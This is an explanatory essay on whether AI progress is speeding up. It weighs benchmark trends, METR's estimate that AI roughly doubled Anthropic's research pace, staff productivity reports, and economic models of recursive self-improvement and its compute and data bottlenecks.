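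*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of the catch-up theory. In this account, the 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Its models started improving about twice as fast, overtook the rest and so set the pace for the industry. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. Because they had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, they then caught up. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as before.

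Epoch AI's scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. Nostalgebraist suspects that this speed-up and the one in 2024 had the same cause, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Alternatively, AI's own help with research may have caused the later speed-up. METR has estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 but is uncertain of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, so its resemblance to the later one is a good reason not to assume that AI's help caused the later one. The resemblance isn't proof, though, because similar speed-ups can have different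 causes.

OpenAI's falling losses may have a similar explanation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The losses began to fall faster at about the same time. If OpenAI solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before, its losses would drop quickly for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. Gw is not certain of this explanation but considers it the default that any other has to beat.

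Two pieces of evidence favour gw's view. First, according to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier. Some of the early improvement in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a larger model. The second is the record that Anthropic published in December. Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR suggests that one reason may be that Anthropic's losses had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's were fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable, but the difference in shape is what one would expect if OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up.

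A catch-up may not explain everything. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to the internal model, and he takes the record as added evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help decide between the explanations. If the newer models used far more compute, the steep fall could be the ordinary result of larger training runs. If they used about the same amount, OpenAI must have found much better methods.

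### Is it an artefact of the tests?

Another objection is that progress did not speed up, and that newer benchmarks merely spread out the scores of newer models. The straight-line trend on WeirdML is consistent with this.

Part of the objection is probably correct for the time horizon. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from passing through the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

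The easy stretch cannot explain the growth that followed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320. That is a doubling about every 113 days, compared with 196 days over the whole record, and all of it took place above the easy range. Both estimates have wide margins of error. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of its range, 170 minutes, the doubling time was about 180 days and most of the speed-up disappears. Still, the best estimate suggests that the easy stretch accounts for only some of the speed-up.

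A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that a line with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI largely avoids this problem by checking its curves against later results. But this method cannot correct for a gradual change in the tests themselves, because the later results would be distorted in the same way.

Evidence other than benchmark scores would help. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which examines an apparent speed-up in early 2026, favours AI companies' revenue because it is the hardest measure to game. Customers have little reason to keep paying for a model that only does well on tests. But revenue can also jump when steadily improving models become good enough for a common job, or when a company finds a better way to sell them. Revenue is therefore better evidence of AI becoming more useful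 than of its abilities growing faster.

The measured speed-up seems unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the tests. It appears at about the same time in mathematics scores, a combined index and the length of software tasks that AI can complete, just after developers changed their training methods in a way that ought to produce real gains. It is much more plausible that the tests exaggerate a real speed-up, and that it is weaker in work that computers cannot easily check.

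### How far back does "ever" go?

Research on machine learning began in the 1950s, and each of these records covers only a small part of the history of AI. OpenAI's losses begin with GPT-3.5 in 2022, Epoch AI's index goes back to late 2021, and METR's time horizon goes back to 2019.

METR's record gives the clearest support for "faster than ever" within its range. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper. GPT-4 had reached about four minutes by March 2023 on METR's newer estimate. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every 220 days, much more slowly than it has since. But the early record includes very few models, and METR did not retest those from before 2023 on its new tasks. Tasks that take seconds also involve little of what makes longer ones difficult, such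 as planning and recovering from mistakes.

GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, scores 109 on the ECI, and GPT-4 scores 126. That gain of about 17 points in 15 months, or roughly 13 a year, is close to the pace of the reasoning era. The best score then rose by less than 2 points over the next 13 months. The average of 8 points a year before the speed-up therefore combines a fast period with a near standstill. GLaM's score is very uncertain (89 to 116), so the early pace might have been anywhere from about 8 points a year to well over 20. The 2024 speed-up may have been partly a return to an earlier pace.

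Before 2019, there is no common measure of AI progress, only separate tests on which progress came in spurts at different times. In the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the main object in a photograph, the winning error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. Image recognition may well have been improving faster in those years than it is today, and the same is probably true of Go between 2015 and 2017. Recent progress is broader, because today's models improve in many fields at once. But no scale covers both an image classifier from 2012 and a language model from 2026, so there is no way to tell whether general progress is faster now.

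## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, and AI's help with research is one possible cause. Agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. The resulting speedup is hard to measure because nobody can run the same company through the same year without AI. Researchers have studied it using company records, trials with programmers, the amount of code staff produce, and staff's own estimates.

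### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to answer this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The benchmark scores covered unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

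The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Ability has no natural scale, and an assumption that stretches the top of it makes recent gains look larger. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would be hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

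When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. This lower figure is probably more accurate if Anthropic's earlier models score too low on AECI, because that would make the gains of later models look too large. But 1.4 may be too low if other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. They also relied on other evidence from inside the company, most of which is not public.

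METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and if the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, to about 1.24 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main factor later.

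Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on the question.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Even the full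 evidence would not settle whether the figure is right, since METR describes much of it as having several plausible interpretations.

Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company publicly put AI's effect on its research at less than a factor of two. A private version of the same report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models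 was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has since crossed the threshold for a doubling. Anthropic's share prospectus says only that the company "may imminently meet" it.

### A lasting change or a single jump?

Some critics have tried to explain the public scores without any large contribution from AI. Nostalgebraist, who thinks Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, points out that the change of pace is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, without internal models. METR agrees that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and the two disagree mainly about why progress has stayed fast in 2026. OpenAI's models kept improving at their new pace after 2024, when nobody credited AI agents with the change, so the fact that Anthropic has kept up its faster pace is weak evidence that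 AI is responsible.

Anthropic may instead have made one large jump with Claude Mythos, a more capable family of models than its earlier Opus line, and otherwise progressed at the old rate. A single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's score rises by 5 points every six months, from 0 to 5 to 10. If the next model gains an extra 8 points and the one after it gains the usual 5, the next two scores are 23 and 28. A straight line fitted to the last three scores rises by 18 points a year, although the underlying pace is still 10. Only later models can show whether the faster pace continues.

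Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who sees only public models could argue that there was just a one-time jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the unreleased models refute this, because their scores continue the steeper climb. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also considers a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone.

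A jump and a faster trend could both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the data quite well. Dprkay suspects that progress was only about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate more recently. This delay would make sense if AI is the cause, because researchers need time to learn how to use a new model and its effects appear only when the next one is trained. But the scores have wide margins of error, and dprkay allows that the pattern may be noise.

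The public evidence is therefore stronger for a speed-up at Anthropic than for any particular size or cause. A late switch to reinforcement learning or a single jump would leave less of the speed-up to attribute to AI, but neither would rule out a contribution from it.

### What the agents do

Records of agents' work are more direct evidence. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That work may not account for a quarter of the progress, because a company still has to wait for whatever its agents do badly. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

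If agents' success rate doubles, the net time they save can more than double, because people have to explain and check the work whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour explaining and checking each. At a 25% success rate, the agent saves 7.5 hours of work, but the researcher spends 5 hours explaining and checking, so the net saving is 2.5 hours. At 50%, the net saving is 10 hours. So agents may have contributed little for a long time and then started to help a great deal within months.

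Companies are also using a lot of AI to get this help. Dprkay reads an OpenAI graph as showing that the tenth of the company's researchers who use AI most were using at least $7,500 worth a day in August, about twice as much as five weeks before. If that figure reflects list prices, the real cost to OpenAI is probably much lower. Even so, spending cannot keep doubling at that rate for long.

### Earlier trials

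A few years ago, it was unclear whether AI sped up experienced programmers. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 open-source software developers. The developers listed tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the developers mostly used AI models from early 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks they misjudged their own speed partly because they were inexperienced with AI. That misjudgement is more relevant today than the slowdown, since much of the later evidence comes from people's estimates of their own speed.

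METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and discussed the new data in its February progress report (METR, 2026). The original design no longer worked because it required developers to do some of their work without AI, and they had become too unwilling to do so.

Developers' reluctance to work without AI can also bias a trial's results. Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would save 80% of the time on three of them and 10% on the rest, for an average of 31%. If the developer withholds those three from the trial because they would be the most tedious without AI, the trial finds a saving of only 10%. The failure of the trial design is itself a sign that AI had become more useful, though an imprecise one, because people may also refuse to give up a tool that makes work more pleasant without making it much faster.

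The NanoGPT speedrun, a public model-training contest, avoids the problem of self-reports because anyone can check the results. But a falling record doesn't prove that AI helped, since people cut the training time from about 45 minutes to about three between mid-2024 and early 2025, before agents could contribute much. In April 2026, METR separated people's contributions from agents', which is a better way to look for AI's effect. Its later tests found that the best agents could make real improvements, but only on small budgets.

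The contest is a limited guide to what happens inside AI companies. Each attempt takes minutes, whereas a company's experiments can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Progress also gets harder as entrants use up the easy ideas, so AI could be helping more and more even if the rate of improvement stays steady.

### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

The most widely quoted evidence of a speed-up is how much code Anthropic's staff produce. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged (added to the company's shared software) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

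Other figures from the same text show rapid improvement. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, made it 52 times as fast in April 2026.

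Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. Even eight times as much code of the same quality would not produce eight times as much research, because researchers also choose questions, design experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues.

Kwa uses a standard model from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to estimate the size of this effect. If a researcher produces an amount *c* of code and an amount *n* of everything else, their total output is

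*Y* = *c*^*β* × *n*^(1−*β*)

where *β* is the share of their time that they spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumes that this was half. If code output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. An eightfold rise in code suggests that researchers find uses for the extra code, perhaps by running more experiments on each idea. If every hour of thinking required a fixed amount of code, even instantaneous coding would at most let researchers spend all their time thinking. That would double the thinking, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa tried a range of less extreme assumptions about how well code and other work replace each other, and most gave results close to 2.8. When he assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant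 code, the result fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

This all assumes the new code is about as valuable as the old. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a job when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra code would reduce Kwa's result to about two. People also use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that shows a project's progress. After considering these problems, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

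A company's progress speeds up less than its researchers do, because they need compute to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the overall speed-up is

(speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make the company progress about 1.7 times as fast. To double the company's pace, they would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. The exact exponents are uncertain, but progress speeds up less than productivity because experiments also need compute. A researcher who can prepare ten experiments in the time it used to take to prepare one may still have enough chips to run only two.

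This helps reconcile the eightfold rise in code with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. The company found that AI helped mostly with engineering and much less with research judgement.

### How far can self-reports be trusted?

Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large speed-ups from AI. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes a company document in which heavy users of one earlier model reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. By March 2026, the median in a staff survey was 4x. In October, staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

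People may mean very different things by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding interpretation of the March figure, in which AI's help is worth as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. It describes a speed-up of that size as very unlikely. An employee who answers "four" might only mean that the tasks they now give to AI would take them four times as long by hand.

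The choice of tasks can inflate that figure. Suppose someone spends an hour using AI to build a chart that would have taken 25 hours by hand. They may report a 25-fold speed-up, but they would never have spent 25 hours on the chart. If it was worth only two hours of their time, the real gain is closer to twofold. As AI makes more of these optional jobs quick, reported speed-ups can rise much faster than useful output.

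Surveys can also have flaws in their design and scoring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Such flaws do not necessarily make AI look more helpful than it is.

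The Slack polls are weaker still, since staff voted with emoji and probably gave the question little thought. METR treated them as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who were 12 times as productive would make the company progress almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate of about twice as fast. The two figures may still be compatible. Cotra calculates that sustaining a doubled pace might require speeding up researchers roughly tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

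## Could that feedback become a runaway?

The feedback becomes a runaway only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, even when the company adds no staff or chips. AI's help could instead speed up research once, without making it accelerate further. Economists test for a runaway by examining how the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached.

### Three growth curves

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that *A* doubles when developers need half as much compute to train a model to a given level of ability. The simplest model of research is

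d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*φ*

where *k* depends on the number of researchers and chips, which stay the same. The exponent *φ* combines two opposite effects. Past discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas.

After *A* doubles, the next doubling has to add twice as much, but progress is 2^*φ* times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1−*φ*) times as long as the last. If the first one takes 12 months, the results are:

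| *φ* | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Time until *A* is about 1,000 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

With *φ* = 1.5 and a first doubling time of 12 months, the doubling times add up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, at which point *A* would be infinite. It passes 1,000 times its starting value only a little over a month before then. A runaway can also be slow. With *φ* = 1.1 and the same first doubling time, *A* would take about 15 years to become infinite.

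The exponent *φ* is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth took more and more research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites that work along with studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Eth and Davidson (2025). Those studies also found elasticities below 1 when nothing else feeds back into research.

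### Adding AI to the loop

Better wheat does not breed wheat, but better AI can do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a second path. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by *a*%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of improvement by *b*%, the total elasticity is

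*φ* + *ab*

Progress accelerates by itself if this total is greater than 1. The growth rate of *A* is d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*, so when *A* rises by 1%, the growth rate goes up only if d*A*/d*t* rises by more than 1%.

If *φ* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8 (all invented numbers), the total is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If better agents raise *b* to 1.6, the total becomes 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The problems are no easier, but the researchers now improve quickly enough to offset their difficulty.

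Full automation of AI research is a different milestone, reached when AI can improve algorithms by itself at least as well as human researchers do, at the same cost. A company could reach that point, get a large one-time increase in speed, and then slow down again as ideas ran out, a possibility that Good's argument doesn't account for. The total elasticity could also pass 1 while people still did part of the work.

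Acceleration need not end in an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite on a finite date, which is stricter than Good's meaning. Elasticities can change as AI improves, so progress might speed up for two years and then level off at a faster rate than before, which they call a growth spurt. A growth spurt could still matter a great deal if AI became superhuman before it ended.

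### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the ECI to find out how close AI is to the threshold. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which combines people and computing power, have each grown about threefold a year. If a threefold gain in efficiency helps as much as a threefold increase in training compute, it adds about 7 points on the index.

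Producing those 7 points took a tripling of research effort, so the loop would sustain itself if they tripled research effort in turn. That is about 15% more effort per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% per point, well below the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is rising.

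This estimate is very rough and could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain comes from a staff survey, and Redwood Research complains that there is almost no public information about it. The figure also covers only labour, while research effort includes experiments that need chips. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour is only a 2.1-fold gain in effort, or about 5% per point.

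However, 9% is an average over the whole period, so it cannot show whether the newest models have crossed the threshold. If AI added nothing during the first ten points and all of its help came with the last six, each of those six was worth 26%. Greenblatt's correction lowers that to about 14%, just short of the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year when improvements made after pretraining are included. If research effort still grew threefold, that effort produced much more progress, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

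But the threefold figure fits the index better. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add about 10 ECI points a year. A threefold gain in efficiency brings the total to 17, close to the 15 points a year that the best models have gained. A tenfold gain would bring it to 25.

Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, because the same progress would then have taken more effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows the starting share, so it is hard to say how much total effort grew. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, which would help fill this gap.

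### From doubled progress to superintelligence within a year

Cotra reaches a much more dramatic conclusion. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and infers how much faster its researchers must be working.

Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If each source used to supply one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require algorithms to supply three. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the total, they would need to speed up 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for a range of two to three, because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

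Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so that with compute fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold then requires four to nine times as much labour.

Her last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months of this, the gain in labour may need to be about tenfold. By this she means researchers working ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

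The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the staff's Slack polls, which supports it only mildly. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 rather than 0.5, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would take only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour, before the adjustment for harder ideas.

Cotra then extrapolates from the past year in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026). AI's contribution took about a year to go from modest to doubling the pace of progress. At the doubled pace, the next doubling should take six months, and the ones after that three months and six weeks. Like Chalmers's series of ever-faster processors, this series has a finite sum, in this case one year. She calls the extrapolation naive and expects software to reach a limit before capability becomes infinite, but she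 thinks the limit is very far away.

The extrapolation assumes that the total elasticity is greater than 1, which is what Cunningham and colleagues try to test. If the pace doubles after each fixed amount of progress, the growth rate rises as a power of the level already reached, and that requires an elasticity above 1. If the old pace multiplied effective compute tenfold a year, her series implies an elasticity of about 1.2. Her estimate of researchers' current speed does not establish that the elasticity is above 1, because a single doubling of the pace is consistent with both her curve and a one-time increase.

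Her tenfold gain in labour does not settle the matter either. Over the 16 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, it would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. But Anthropic's best internal model in October was newer than Opus 4.8. If it scored ten points higher, the same gain over 26 points would again be 9% per point. Allowing for the compute that experiments need would lower both figures.

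The two accounts also treat compute differently. Self-sustaining acceleration means progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of people and chips, but Anthropic had more of both in October 2026 than a year earlier. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute, he puts AI's share of the speed-up at less than half, compared with METR's 80%.

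Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if experimental compute also doubles. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation of the speed-up, but training compute is not the same as compute for experiments.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) mostly side with Cotra in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate the speed-up from AI at 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They infer that each ECI point has recently added more to research than earlier points did, the change that would push the loop over the threshold. One of their models predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

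Tom Davidson, whose simplified model they used for that prediction, is less convinced. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he finds the evidence strong that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate that progress would then keep accelerating. He concludes that it "could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

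### Will researchers run short of experiments?

The biggest disagreement is about what happens when AI multiplies research labour but the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Experiments already use most of the chips that AI companies devote to research. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, rather than to final training runs.

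The effect of more labour depends on how well it can replace compute. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute, ten times as much labour brings no extra progress once the chips are fully occupied. Under Greenblatt's formula, it brings about 3.5 times as much progress. If labour and compute were equally important and perfectly interchangeable, it would bring 5.5 times as much. More labour could produce more progress from the same chips if researchers chose experiments better, stopped hopeless ones earlier or learned more from small models.

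Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from how companies changed their use of labour and compute when the relative prices of the two changed, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. A more direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

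The most pessimistic view is that faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute grows faster too. Davidson thinks Anthropic's recent record already rules this out, because progress has roughly doubled. His inference depends on his belief that only labour growth has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, the evidence against a bottleneck is much weaker. Davidson also accepts that a compute shortage could take effect later, after AI has multiplied labour several times more.

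GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, is more optimistic about the loop. Its paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now do the most advanced AI research, while companies could run enough copies of an AI researcher to do the work of millions more. It cites preliminary evidence that this workforce could overcome both diminishing returns and delays from the tasks that are hardest to automate. But a company would have to divide its computing power between running the AI researchers and running their experiments.

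More copies also help less if they all find the same ideas. On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents soon ran out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare this to picking apples, where pickers quickly take the apples within reach and adding more pickers of the same height does not help much. A more capable model, like a taller picker, may find improvements that earlier models could not reach, so AI research could still accelerate if new models arrived quickly enough.

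Some ideas also work only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might therefore discover methods they could not yet use.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of *A* and training compute. If training compute is 100 units, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company can use more compute for training.

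Researchers may have found so many large-scale methods only because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply stopped growing, they or their AI systems could look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do. This makes a permanent halt less likely, but changing direction would take time, and nobody knows how much such methods could achieve.

### Data, chips and power

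Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered text and better material for training after pretraining. If so, faster research on algorithms would not help for long without new data. Ho and colleagues (2024) find instead that most improvements let models learn more from the data they already have.

Removing poor text from a training set helps once, while new practice problems for reinforcement learning can keep helping, and AI can write many of them if a computer can check the answers. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to slow progress in skills that are hard to check than in the programming skills that AI research uses most.

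The total computing power of the world's AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and that growth has supported much of the recent progress. By the estimates above, larger training runs add about 10 ECI points a year and better algorithms add about 7. If training runs stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to maintain the present pace, and chips for experiments would also run short.

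The growth of training runs is already likely to slow. They have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the total supply of chips is growing now. If both trends continued, the largest runs would take up an ever larger share of all chips. Data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

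A shortage of chips or power does not rule out a runaway, since the condition for self-sustaining acceleration already assumes that the supply is fixed. But it would block an economic loop that could help, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total feedback over the threshold even if software alone fell short, though it would work more slowly because companies have to build chips and data centres. The loop also needs money, which now comes largely from investors. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and investors may stop paying for larger data centres if they come to expect slower growth.

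### Is human judgement the bottleneck?

If AI speeds up only part of research, the remaining parts soon limit overall progress. Thorstad raised this bottleneck problem, and it is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. AI can already do well at making existing code run faster, which can be tested quickly, but finding out whether a new model design is better takes much longer.

People may also have to choose the research questions. Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is progress on a skill many people expected to remain human, although choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which projects are worth months of work.

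AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, which GovAI cites as evidence of rapid automation. The remaining work may be harder to automate, and it could include most of the decisions that determine how fast the company advances.

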